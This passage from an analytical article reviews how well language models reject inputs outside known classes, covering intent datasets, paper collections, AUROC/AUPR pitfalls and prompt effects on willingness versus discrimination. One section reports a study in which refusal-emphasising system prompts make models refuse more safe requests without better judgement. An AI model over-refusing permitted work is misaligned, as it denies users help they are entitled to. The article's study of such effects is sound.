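| PubMed | GPT-4o mini | 1 and 0 | 0.51 | 65 and 8 | 0.85 |
| PubMed | DeepSeek-V3 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 82 and 12 | 0.94 |

DeepSeek-V3 on Cora is the clearest case of a shift in willingness to reject. Its recall rose from 34% to 87%, but its false rejection rate also rose, from 10% to 49%. The criterion c fell from 0.84 to −0.54, while d′ rose only from 0.85 to 1.14. If d′ had stayed at 0.85, the model would have correctly rejected about 89 papers at a false rejection rate of 49%, and it correctly rejected 97. The extra eight are weak evidence that it became better at telling inputs apart, because the rise in d′ is about as large as its standard error at this sample size.

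GPT-3.5-turbo also became more willing to reject on Cora, where its rejections rose from 4 to 34. It may have become better at telling inputs apart too, but four rejections are too few to show how good it was before. Xu and colleagues remark that this model sometimes "does not dare to say 'none'". The long prompt only partly changed that, and the model still rejected just 6 of 200 papers on PubMed.

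For GPT-4o mini on Cora, the long prompt slightly reduced the number of rejections, even though it made rejection the default in doubtful cases. The model wrongly rejected six fewer ID papers but missed three more OOD papers. This is a small gain in discrimination at best, and it could easily be chance. With the short prompt, the model rejected 112 papers, exactly as many as were truly OOD, but a quarter of those rejections were wrong. A developer who checked only the share of rejected papers would have missed these errors.

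On PubMed, GPT-4o mini rejected 77% of OOD papers and 7% of ID papers with the long prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 98% and 10%. Their labels had carried practically no information with the short prompt, but now separated OOD from ID papers well, with d′ at about 2.2 and 3.2. The short-prompt results are almost no evidence of how well the models could already discriminate, because a model with excellent discrimination would also reject nothing if its cut-off were very high. The long prompt may have improved the models' judgement by defining OOD, or it may only have lowered a cut-off that was far too high.

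Newer models have since replaced all three, so the counts are mainly useful as an illustration of how to interpret such a test.

### A high AUPR without a single rejection

With the short prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 rejected no PubMed papers, yet their AUPR was 0.71, far above the 0.42 expected from guessing.

The high value comes from the way some software draws the precision-recall curve. A detector that accepts everything gives all papers the same score, so the only threshold that rejects anything rejects all of them. This gives one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.42. The widely used Python library scikit-learn adds an end point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, as documented for `sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_curve`. A straight line between the two points has an area of (1 + 0.42)/2 = 0.71 under it, which includes precision at recall levels that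 the detector never reaches.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.average precision score* warns that such straight-line interpolation "can be too optimistic" and uses a different calculation. Average precision multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point, which gives 0.42 for a detector that rejects nothing.

The choice of method can reverse a comparison. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected six PubMed papers, five of them correctly. This is slightly better than rejecting none, but the reported AUPR fell from 0.71 to 0.64, whereas average precision would have risen from 0.42 to 0.44. R and F avoid this problem for hard labels.

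### Naming outliers in the prompt

Grote and colleagues use "explicit" for prompts that ask directly about outliers and "implicit" for prompts that ask the model to choose a class, with "unknown" as an option. They wrote two versions of each, one with examples from known classes only and one that also includes examples from unknown classes. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, a set of 64 intents for voice assistants. They ran each combination five times, which gave 60 results per prompt.

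The researchers compared prompts in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and checks whether they favour one prompt. They also computed the rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 if one prompt does better in almost every pair. Implicit prompts had higher precision than explicit ones (p < 0.001, correlation about 1). The explicit prompt without unknown-class examples had the highest recall and the highest F1, which combines precision and recall. The 60 results are not independent because they share four models and three datasets, but the direction of the differences was very consistent.

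The paper contradicts itself about whether examples of unknown classes help the explicit prompt. It says in one sentence that they raise recall and F1, but in the main result the version without them ranks first on both measures.

If the share of OOD messages stays the same, higher recall with lower precision implies a higher false rejection rate. The explicit prompt therefore made the models more willing to reject. Grote and colleagues do not give false rejection rates for the prompts, so it is unclear whether the models' ability to tell inputs apart also changed. The higher F1 doesn't show that it did, because rejecting more messages can raise F1 when OOD messages are common. In this test, 20% of the classes were unknown, but the test set included all of their messages and only 40% of the messages from known classes. If the classes were equal in size, about 38% of the test messages would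 be OOD.

The study also compared the language models, given the implicit prompt without unknown-class examples, with three small classifiers trained on a few examples per class. By majority vote within each group, the language models were right on 42% of OOD messages and the trained classifiers on 38%. The language models were wrong on 7% of messages from known classes, so they falsely rejected at most 7% of those messages. They tended to accept messages rather than reject them.

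The two groups often missed different OOD messages. The phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together, was 0.14 for errors on unknown classes and 0.50 for errors on known ones. Both groups failed on 39% of OOD messages, close to the 36% expected if their errors were unrelated. A system that rejected a message whenever either group did would have caught 61%, but it would also have made every false rejection that either group made. Grote and colleagues did not test such a system. They suggest sending disagreements to a person, which would make use of the groups' different errors without rejecting every message they disagree on.

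### Evidence from other decisions

Newer studies of related decisions also find that prompts change willingness more reliably than discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests, where refusal corresponds to rejection. They varied the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a request. Prompts that emphasised refusal gave an average c of 0.30, and prompts that emphasised answering gave 0.55. All 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts. For a model with d′ = 2.35, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise correct refusals from 73% to 81% and false refusals from 4% to 7%.

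The prompts had smaller effects on d′, and these varied between models. Clearer instructions, including some that told the model to refuse when unsure, raised willingness without reliably improving discrimination. The instruction to refuse when unsure closely resembles one in the long prompt of Xu and colleagues. Refusing a dangerous request is a different task from noticing that a message fits no class, and Gupta and Tanwisuth had only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, a prompt that produces more rejections may not have improved a model's judgement. Any instruction to be cautious, including the sceptical prompt that Sali and Toraman tested, should therefore be checked for its effect on discrimination as well as willingness.

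A preference for one answer word can also look like reluctance. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, and most answered "yes" too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question for 16 models, so that "no" meant using the tool. In four of them, a preference for the word "no" explained most of the apparent caution, while the other twelve remained cautious after the researchers corrected for it. In OOD detection, a preference for "no" would reduce rejections if the prompt asks "Is this an outlier?" and increase them if it asks "Does this belong to the class?" A developer can check for this preference by asking both questions about the same inputs.

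Making a model more willing to reject inputs helps only when it rejects too little. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of copies of models, then trained the original models on the copies' outputs to make them more willing to act. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had already been too willing.

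### When OOD inputs are rare

How willing a model should be to reject inputs depends on how common OOD inputs are. About half of the papers in the test by Xu and colleagues were OOD, but the share can be much lower in real traffic. The benchmark in *Reject or Not?* uses logged requests to smart-home assistants, and the assistant should reject 595 of the 11,913 requests (5.0%).

Suppose the bank uses a detector with a recall of 75% and a false rejection rate of 32%, the rates GPT-4o mini had on Cora with the short prompt. Out of 2,000 messages, 100 are OOD and 1,900 are ID. The detector correctly rejects 75 OOD messages and wrongly rejects 608 ID messages, so 11% of its 683 rejections are right. On Cora, 75% of the rejections were right with practically the same recall and false rejection rate, because 56% of the papers were OOD.

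The odds that a rejection is right equal the odds that an input is OOD multiplied by R/F, the recall divided by the false rejection rate. If 5% of inputs are OOD, the odds that an input is OOD are 1 to 19, so R must be at least 19 times F for at least half of the rejections to be right. With a recall of 75%, the false rejection rate could be at most 3.9%. DeepSeek-V3 achieved the best AUROC in the test on PubMed, but its rates there would make only 33% of rejections right. GPT-4o mini's rates on PubMed would make 37% right because it had fewer false rejections.

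The bank's detector looks better if the developer cares about the messages it lets through. Of those 1,317 messages, 25 are OOD, which is 1.9% instead of 5%. Someone collecting clean data with plenty to spare might accept losing a third of the good inputs, but a chat assistant would be refusing about one in three supported requests.

Whether a prompt is worth using also depends on how rare OOD inputs are. The long prompt improved DeepSeek-V3's AUROC on Cora. But if R and F changed by the same amounts when only 5% of inputs were OOD, the long prompt would catch about 26 more OOD inputs per 1,000 inputs and wrongly reject about 367 more ID inputs. It would be worth using only if missing an OOD input were at least 14 times as bad as wrongly rejecting an ID input.

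A developer could try stating the expected share of OOD inputs in the prompt, but models may not adjust by the right amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with six open-weight models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. If the stated share of one class falls from 50% to 5%, an ideal judge lowers the log-odds of that class by ln 19, or about 2.9, for every text. The base models, which had not been trained as assistants, adjusted too little, while most of the assistant versions adjusted too much. If OOD detection follows the same pattern, an assistant model would reject too rarely when told that OOD messages are rare, so the developer would have to measure R and F again with the new prompt.

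## How the number and closeness of the known classes affect detection

The same prompt can work well with one list of known classes and badly with another, depending on how many classes there are and how closely the OOD inputs resemble them. These two properties often change together. For example, adding banking classes to a bank's assistant leaves fewer banking requests that are unlike all the known classes. Some experiments, however, change only one of the two.

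### When a neighbouring class almost fits

A model can reject a far-OOD input, such as the request for a soup recipe, on its topic alone, but it cannot do this with a near-OOD one. If the bank supported car loans, a request for a boat loan would share most of its wording and purpose with a known class, and the model would have to notice the difference between a boat and a car. Every intent in BANKING77 concerns banking, so an OOD message is usually this close to a known intent. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled. No known intent covered cancelled top-ups, and ChatGPT chose the intent for charges on top-ups by bank transfer.

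Models from 2026 still have trouble rejecting inputs that resemble the known classes. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) tested several of them on support tickets, with eight or nine possible queues and the option "None of these". In one test, half of the tickets had their own queue removed from the list. In another, half of the inputs were film reviews or newsgroup posts. Claude Opus 5.5 made the right decision on 69.7% of inputs in the test with unrelated texts, but on only 18.7% in the test with missing queues. Since half of the tickets in the latter test had no correct queue, it rejected at most 37% of those, and by the same reasoning it found the right queue for at most 37% of the others. The queues evidently overlap a lot, so some of the wrongly accepted tickets may have fitted another queue reasonably well.

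Closeness can matter more than the number of classes. When Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT about 38 known intents from BANKING77, it rejected 22% of OOD messages. With about 38 known intents from CLINC150, which covers ten domains, it rejected 58%. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small trained classifier. The classifier named the right class for 85.9% of messages with CLINC150's 150 intents and for 77.9% with BANKING77's 77 intents.

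### Why a long list makes rejection harder

A longer list of known classes gives an OOD message more chances to resemble one of them. If a bank adds a class for car loans, a message about a boat loan gains a close match and keeps all its old ones. A long list also makes the prompt longer, and a model may overlook a class name or an instruction in a long prompt. Shortening the text without removing classes helps only with this second problem, because an OOD message can still resemble a known class even when the model reads every word correctly.

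Marín's own model, also called ZeroPoint, provides some evidence on the first problem. This small decision model, trained partly on CLINC150, processes long lists in blocks of 20 options rather than all at once. Its share of correct decisions still fell from 83.5% with 50 options to 68.2% with 150. The AUROC for ranking inputs without a right option above inputs with one fell from 0.93 to 0.90. ZeroPoint gives each option a weight, and the small weights of unsuitable options add up. When no option was right, their median combined weight was 7% of the reject option's weight with 20 options and 207% with 150. Processing the list in blocks may also have reduced accuracy, since the model cannot compare options in different blocks.

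### ChatGPT and trained detectors

Wang and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on both intent datasets. They made 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents known, treated the rest as OOD, and averaged three results for each setting. For comparison, they trained several detectors on labelled messages from the known intents. One, UniNL, learns to place messages with the same intent close together and scores a new message by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The table gives OOD recall.

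| Intents known | BANKING77: ChatGPT | BANKING77: UniNL | CLINC150: ChatGPT | CLINC150: UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 93% | 58% | 77% |
| 50% | 22% | 78% | 37% | 80% |
| 75% | 16% | 86% | 33% | 84% |

ChatGPT's recall fell as the number of known intents grew, while UniNL's showed no such trend. However, each split also changes which messages count as OOD. The OOD messages in the 75% split could be harder to detect than those in the 25% split, so the table alone doesn't show that the longer list of known intents caused the fall.

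In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of OOD intents at 20 and varied the number of known ones. They also tried adding examples of each known intent to ChatGPT's prompt. The figures are again OOD recall.

| Known intents | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, 1 example per intent | ChatGPT, 5 examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
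| 20 | 48.5% | 62.4% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 45.6% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

Without examples, ChatGPT lost 41 percentage points when the number of known intents rose from 5 to 40, while UniNL lost 14. ChatGPT would have lost more if every class carried the same independent risk of a false match, since a recall of 72.6% with 5 classes would then imply about 8% with 40. Some OOD messages presumably resemble none of the added classes, so the model keeps rejecting them as the list grows.

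Examples helped most when there were few known intents. With five intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT was right on 89.1% of all messages, slightly ahead of UniNL at 88.4%. With 40 intents, going from one example of each to five raised accuracy on ID messages from 77% to 87%, which matched UniNL, but lowered OOD recall from 46% to 33%. Wang and colleagues suggest that too many examples act as noise for OOD detection. The model may also have rejected fewer messages of either kind, which would raise ID accuracy and lower OOD recall.

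Using a stronger model barely improved OOD detection at the time. With 20 known intents and no examples, GPT-4 rejected 49.5% of OOD messages and ChatGPT 48.5%, although GPT-4 classified 87.5% of ID messages correctly and ChatGPT only 74.8%.

### GPT-4o on six datasets

In November 2025, Sali and Toraman published a broader test of GPT-4o, using a version from August 2024. Besides CLINC150 and BANKING77, they used DSTC Finance, a public dataset with 38 intents, and three private datasets from real banking (88 intents), insurance (62) and telecommunications (58) systems. Half of the intents in each dataset were known and half were OOD.

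The table shows OOD recall in percent, averaged over three runs, for the tool prompt, the five-class shortlist, the hybrid check of one class and a trained baseline. The baseline is a small classifier that rejects a message if its confidence is below 0.9. The last column is the average ID F1 across the six datasets, which falls when a method rejects ID messages or confuses known classes.

| Method | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | DSTC Finance | Banking (private) | Insurance (private) | Telecoms (private) | Average ID F1 |
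|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 42.5 | 56.0 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 81.9 |
| Zero-shot, full list | 66.0 | 82.9 | 92.3 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| Zero-shot, shortlist | 58.9 | 74.5 | 87.8 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| 10 examples per class, full list | 54.9 | 87.1 | 92.7 | 84.3 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| 10 examples per class, shortlist | 58.6 | 91.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
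| 45 examples per class, full list | 53.9 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 84.5 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 89.5 |
| 45 examples per class, shortlist | 56.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 62.7 | 96.8 | 95.9 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 89.6 |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 84.0 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 94.0 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 84.7 |
| Hybrid, contrastive prompt | 70.7 | 96.4 | 94.1 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 89.4 |

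Zero-shot GPT-4o rejected far more OOD messages than the trained baseline on the public datasets, but this baseline is weak. With half of the intents known, UniNL, a stronger trained detector, had an OOD recall of 80% on CLINC150 and 78% on BANKING77, compared with 83% and 66% for zero-shot GPT-4o. UniNL also had a higher ID F1 on both datasets. The two studies used different test messages, so small differences between their results mean little. GPT-4o was not clearly better than a good trained detector, but it had the advantage of needing no labelled messages.

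### Examples and the sceptical prompt

Adding ten examples per class lowered GPT-4o's OOD recall on four of the six datasets, with the largest falls on BANKING77 (from 66.0% to 54.9%) and the insurance data (from 80.7% to 70.7%). But false rejections also fell sharply. If about half of the test messages were OOD, the published recall and OOD F1 imply that the false rejection rate fell from about 19% to 5% on BANKING77 and from about 20% to 5% on the insurance data. GPT-4o therefore rejected fewer inputs but distinguished OOD inputs from known ones better, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8 on BANKING77.

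These rates are estimates. For the trained baseline on BANKING77, the published recall and F1 cannot both be right under the usual definition of F1. A recall of 42.5% allows an F1 of at most 59.6, but the reported F1 is 61.1. The figures used for the estimates do not have this inconsistency.

The hybrid prompts differ mainly in how readily they lead the model to label an input OOD. The balanced prompt tells the model to allow for different ways of phrasing the same intent, and the sceptical one tells it to look closely for subtle differences. The sceptical prompt raised OOD recall on all six datasets, by 21 points on BANKING77 and by 3 on CLINC150. By the same estimate, it also raised the false rejection rate from about 5% to 12% on BANKING77 and from 4% to 13% on CLINC150. d′ hardly changed, going from about 2.0 to 2.2 on BANKING77 and staying close to 3.6 on CLINC150.

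The sceptical prompt is therefore a reasonable choice for BANKING77 if OOD messages are common, since it catches many more of them. On CLINC150, the balanced prompt already caught 97% of OOD messages, and the sceptical one added many false rejections for little gain. On the three private datasets, Sali and Toraman found the contrastive prompt the most consistent. It had the highest OOD F1 of the three hybrid prompts, probably because its extra messages from the second- and third-ranked intents show where the proposed class ends.

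### Weaker models and longer lists

Sali and Toraman repeated four of the methods on three datasets with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. With the full list and no examples, both models rejected far fewer OOD messages than GPT-4o. On CLINC150, OOD recall was 81% for GPT-4o, 55% for Gemini and 56% for Llama. With the balanced hybrid prompt, all three had OOD recall between 95% and 97% and ID F1 of about 95. The weaker models evidently did worse with 75 classes than with one, although the hybrid method also used labelled messages.

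The researchers also varied the number of known classes directly. They set aside a quarter of the intents as OOD and kept that set fixed, then gave GPT-4o a third, two thirds or all of the remaining intents. Each larger list included all the intents from the smaller ones.

| Dataset and number of known classes | Zero-shot | 10 examples per class | Hybrid, balanced | Hybrid, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
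| CLINC150: 37, 74, 112 | 87, 82, 79 | 91, 87, 78 | 98, 97, 95 | 97, 96, 94 |
| DSTC Finance: 9, 18, 29 | 98, 95, 92 | 96, 91, 93 | 99, 97, 97 | 100, 95, 94 |
| Insurance: 17, 33, 51 | 90, 83, 82 | 88, 80, 64 | 88, 79, 82 | 90, 91, 93 |

The numbers are OOD recall in percent. This comparison is better evidence for an effect of list length than the three splits of Wang and colleagues, because the OOD intents stayed the same. Zero-shot recall fell by 6 to 9 points on every dataset. The balanced hybrid lost only about 3 points on CLINC150, as expected, because its prompts to the language model never include the full list.

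On the insurance data, the contrastive hybrid's recall rose slightly as the number of known intents grew, but its F1 for separating ID from OOD messages fell from 89 to 80. More false rejections could explain both changes. With more classes and few training messages, the first classifier is more likely to propose the wrong intent and so cause a false rejection. Part of the fall in F1 may also come from the test mix, since OOD intents made up half of all intents in the smallest version of the dataset and a quarter in the largest.

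The effect of prompt length on the problem is less clear. Going from 10 to 45 examples per class increased the number of example messages in the CLINC150 prompt from 750 to 3,375, but OOD recall fell by only 1.5 points, and by 1 point on BANKING77. GPT-4o could evidently handle a much longer prompt when the classes stayed the same, although any benefit from the extra examples may have hidden some harm from the added length. Without examples, the shortlist lowered recall even though it made the prompt shorter. With ten examples per class, it raised recall on all six datasets, so removing text may have helped there.

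### Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4o

Sali and Toraman compare their results with those of Wang and colleagues to show how quickly models have improved. With half of the BANKING77 intents known, ChatGPT's zero-shot OOD F1 was 33.8 and GPT-4o's was 71.6. On CLINC150, the scores were 51.4 and 84.5.

The studies used the same datasets and the same share of known intents, but probably not the same known intents. This matters because the unknown intents are closer to the known ones in some divisions than in others. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's OOD results varied more than UniNL's across five random divisions. The prompts also differed, since ChatGPT received a plain list and could invent labels, while GPT-4o had to call one of the supplied tools. Sali and Toraman used at most ten test messages per intent, while Wang and colleagues used about 30.

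These differences make the size of the improvement uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. GPT-4o's ID F1 was also higher, at 77 against 55 on BANKING77 and 89 against 70 on CLINC150, so its higher OOD recall did not come merely from rejecting more inputs of every kind. On CLINC150, ChatGPT's recall fell from 58% to 33% as the number of known intents rose from about 38 to 112, and GPT-4o's fell from 87% to 79% over nearly the same range. Some of the difference between these drops may come from the test design, because the OOD intents changed in the ChatGPT test but not in the GPT-4o test.

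### Broad classes

Classes also differ in how much they cover. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested the effect of this difference with 20 narrow intents about shopping for laptops. Half were requests for recommendations, such as laptops below a certain price, and half were questions about a particular product. They built broader classes by merging up to five intents of the same kind, and gave the models between one and five of these classes. They repeated each setting with ten random selections.

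The language models, from the Claude and Mistral families, separated ID from OOD messages less well as the classes became broader and more numerous. Both changes reduced detection performance more for the language models than for a small trained classifier. Broader classes had little effect on the language models' accuracy on ID messages, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would have missed the decline in detection.

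One likely reason is that models interpret a broad class as even broader than it is. For example, if a class combines requests for laptops below a certain price with requests for laptops that are easy to return, a model could take it to cover all requests for laptop recommendations and wrongly accept one for laptops that can arrive within a week. However, the merged classes were combined at random, so they may have been hard partly because they lacked a clear theme. A class such as "any problem with a card" is broad but has a fairly clear boundary. The prompts also included examples and generated descriptions, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

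The same study's data from deployed shopping assistants show that the number of classes can be a poor guide to detection on its own. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 96% of out-of-scope queries on a dataset with 8 intents and 59% on one with 13. On questions from a product forum, with the same 13 intents, it rejected 4%. The best of the seven language models rejected 27% on the forum questions, and the trained classifier rejected none.

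### Tests published in 2026

Rodrigues and Vas (2026) provide the most direct recent comparison on CLINC150 in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, the names of all 150 intents and tested it on 4,500 supported queries and the dataset's 1,000 out-of-scope queries. It rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a text encoder that they fine-tuned on the full training set. RoBERTa was more accurate on supported queries, at 96.0% compared with 89.2%.

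Rodrigues and Vas conclude that Claude is much better at abstaining than RoBERTa, but their figures suggest that it was mostly more willing to abstain. Recall and F1 together imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 158 supported queries, or 3.5%, and RoBERTa only about 11, or 0.2%. The resulting d′ is 2.9 for Claude and 3.0 for RoBERTa. With a lower cut-off for rejection, RoBERTa might have caught about as many out-of-scope queries as Claude while wrongly rejecting a similar number of supported ones. Claude's result is still impressive, because it had no training examples and RoBERTa had 15,250.

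This test used CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries rather than intents held out from the list. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) used held-out intents, repeating the tests of Sali and Toraman with newer decision models. Without examples, Jev had a macro-F1 of 86.0 on CLINC150 and 71.2 on BANKING77, just above GPT-4o's 83.7 and 69.4. The balanced hybrid scored higher, with 95.7 and 83.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and two other decision models also scored below the hybrid on both datasets.

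Šuppa and Kopčan had to reconstruct the division into known and OOD intents, so the small lead over GPT-4o is not reliable. Macro-F1 also gives every label equal weight, so the reject label is only one of 76 on CLINC150, even though half of the test messages are OOD. An improvement in macro-F1 could therefore come mostly from better choices among the known intents. Šuppa and Kopčan tentatively attribute the hybrid's lead to labelling conventions that aren't stated in the intent names. The hybrid can learn such conventions from its labelled examples.

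No published study appears to report the OOD recall of the leading chat models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, on held-out intents from CLINC150 or BANKING77. Marín tested both models but did not use public intent datasets because the models might have seen the data in training. On Marín's newly written set of everyday requests and support tickets, they made the right decision in about 93% of cases. They had only four to nine options to choose from, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do for a bank with 40 classes or an assistant with 150.

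## How accurate the labels are

Outside intent detection, the most direct accuracy figures come from collections of documents. In April 2025, Xu, Yao and colleagues, in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini to accept or reject 1,000 texts from each of four collections. Half the texts were in-distribution and half were out-of-distribution. Cora and Citeseer contain computer science papers, PubMed contains papers on diabetes, and Wiki-CS contains Wikipedia articles on computing. The researchers hid some classes in each collection, gave the model the names of the others, and told it to answer "none" if a text fit none of them.

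| Collection | Known classes | Accuracy of GPT-4o mini | Best AUROC of a trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4 of 7 | 71.9% | 0.91 |
| Citeseer | 3 of 6 | 72.6% | 0.78 |
| PubMed | 2 of 3 | 84.1% | 0.66 |
| Wiki-CS | 4 of 10 | 74.7% | 0.89 |

Accuracy here is the share of accept-or-reject decisions that were right, so confusing two known classes does not count as an error. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the result for PubMed is clearly different from the other three, which are nearly the same.

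With equal numbers of ID and OOD texts, accuracy equals the AUROC of the hard labels, which allows a rough comparison with trained detectors. The last column gives the best result from five detectors that Xu and colleagues trained without OOD examples, using 20 labelled texts per known class and the citations or hyperlinks between texts. GPT-4o mini did better only on PubMed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o mini because its labels reflect a single cut-off.

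Different kinds of error can produce the same accuracy. On Cora, a model would score 71.9% if it rejected all OOD papers and 56% of ID papers, or if it rejected 44% of OOD papers and no ID papers. GPT-4o mini was probably between these extremes, since its rates on Cora with the short prompt in March (75% recall, 32% false rejections) would give 71.6% accuracy on a balanced test.

### Comparing detectors at the same false rejection rate

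Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Meets Topology*, compared GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with their own detector, TNT-OOD, which learns from labelled texts and the links between them. TNT-OOD produces a score, so the researchers could set its threshold to accept the same share of ID texts as each language model. They compared how many OOD texts each detector wrongly accepted.

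| Collection and language model | OOD texts accepted by the language model | OOD texts accepted by TNT-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GPT-4o mini | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Cora, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.6% | 17.3% |
| Wiki-CS, GPT-4o mini | 51.3% | 30.4% |
| Wiki-CS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.3% | 24.4% |

TNT-OOD accepted fewer OOD texts in all four comparisons, by about 10 to 21 percentage points. Both detectors in each row have the same false rejection rate, so a greater overall tendency to reject texts cannot explain the difference. But TNT-OOD had two advantages. It used links that the language models never received, and the researchers matched the rates using the true labels of the test texts, which a deployed detector would not have when setting its threshold.

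The two language models are hard to compare because the paper does not give the matched rates. However, TNT-OOD accepted fewer OOD texts when matched with Gemini than with GPT-4o mini, so its threshold was stricter and Gemini must have rejected more ID texts. On Cora, the stricter threshold lowered the share of OOD texts that TNT-OOD accepted by 8 points, while Gemini's share was only 6 points below GPT-4o mini's. Gemini's higher OOD recall there could therefore come entirely from rejecting more texts. On Wiki-CS, TNT-OOD's share fell by 6 points and Gemini's was 17 points below GPT-4o mini's, which suggests that Gemini was also better at distinguishing OOD texts from ID texts.

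Newer models have replaced both language models, and no equivalent results for the leading models of 2026 appear to be available for these collections.

### News, reviews and text messages

Zero-shot results look much better in *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for anomaly detection, the task of finding texts that differ from normal ones. Each dataset has one or more normal categories and one anomalous category. The language model receives the names of the normal categories and writes an explanation followed by an anomaly score. In a second setting, it also receives the name of the anomalous category. The table shows AUROC for ranking anomalous texts above normal ones.

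| Dataset | Normal categories | Anomaly | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, anomaly named | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3 | World news | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BBC News | 4 | Entertainment | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| IMDB Reviews | 1 | Negative reviews | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| N24 News | 23 | Food | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
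| SMS Spam | 1 | Spam | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In tests by Yang and colleagues, when the prompt didn't name the anomaly, GPT-4o beat the best trained method on two of the five datasets, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on one. The paper concludes that both models consistently outperform the trained methods, but for GPT-4o this is true only if the prompt names the anomaly. A developer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't write such a prompt.

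Several of these tasks are probably easier than sorting scientific papers. The news datasets other than N24 News have only three or four broad normal categories, such as sport and business, and the anomaly is a whole category with its own subject matter. The film reviews are easier still, because a review that isn't positive is usually negative, so the name of the normal category is almost enough to identify the anomaly.

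N24 News is closer to the bank's problem, with 23 normal categories that include Health, Travel, Style and Opinion. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.77 there, and rose to 0.99 when the prompt named Food as the anomaly. The model could evidently recognise articles about food but had difficulty judging that they belonged to none of the 23 categories.

The scores also leave out texts for which a model gave no usable answer. This happened with Llama 3.1 on 552 of the 32,109 AG News texts when it was given only the normal categories. One was a column about an Aboriginal-owned tour company. The model repeatedly wrote that travel was not a listed category and that Sports was the closest, until it reached its length limit. Such failures are too rare to change the AUROC much, but this one occurred on the kind of text that a detector should reject.

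### Two conflicting results for PubMed

The 84.1% accuracy on PubMed conflicts with an earlier result from the same group. In the March test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rejected only one of 200 PubMed papers with the short prompt, and its AUROC was 0.506. The prompt printed in the April paper is nearly identical, and both studies list classes 0 and 1 as known, which leaves class 2 as OOD.

Chance cannot explain the difference. An accuracy of 84.1% on a balanced test requires an OOD recall of at least 68%, even with no false rejections. At that rate, the model would have rejected about 57 or more of the 84 OOD papers in the March test. A mistake in reading the model's answers is also unlikely, because the short prompt produced 112 rejections on Cora, where its AUROC of 0.716 is close to the 71.9% from April. An update to GPT-4o mini between the two tests could explain the difference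 only if it greatly changed the results on PubMed and left those on Cora unchanged.

Different class names could have had this effect. Neither paper gives the names that the model received, but the April paper describes the PubMed classes as experimental studies, type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes. If the class numbers follow that order, the OOD papers are about type 2 diabetes. The name "type 1 diabetes" clearly excludes them, but "experimental studies" could cover many of them, so whether a model rejects a laboratory study of type 2 diabetes may depend on the wording of the first name.

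The April result more likely came from the long prompt, or a similar one, even though the paper prints the short one. GPT-4o mini's AUROC with the long prompt was 0.852 in March, close to 84.1%. The Cora results fit either prompt, because the long one scored 0.737 there.

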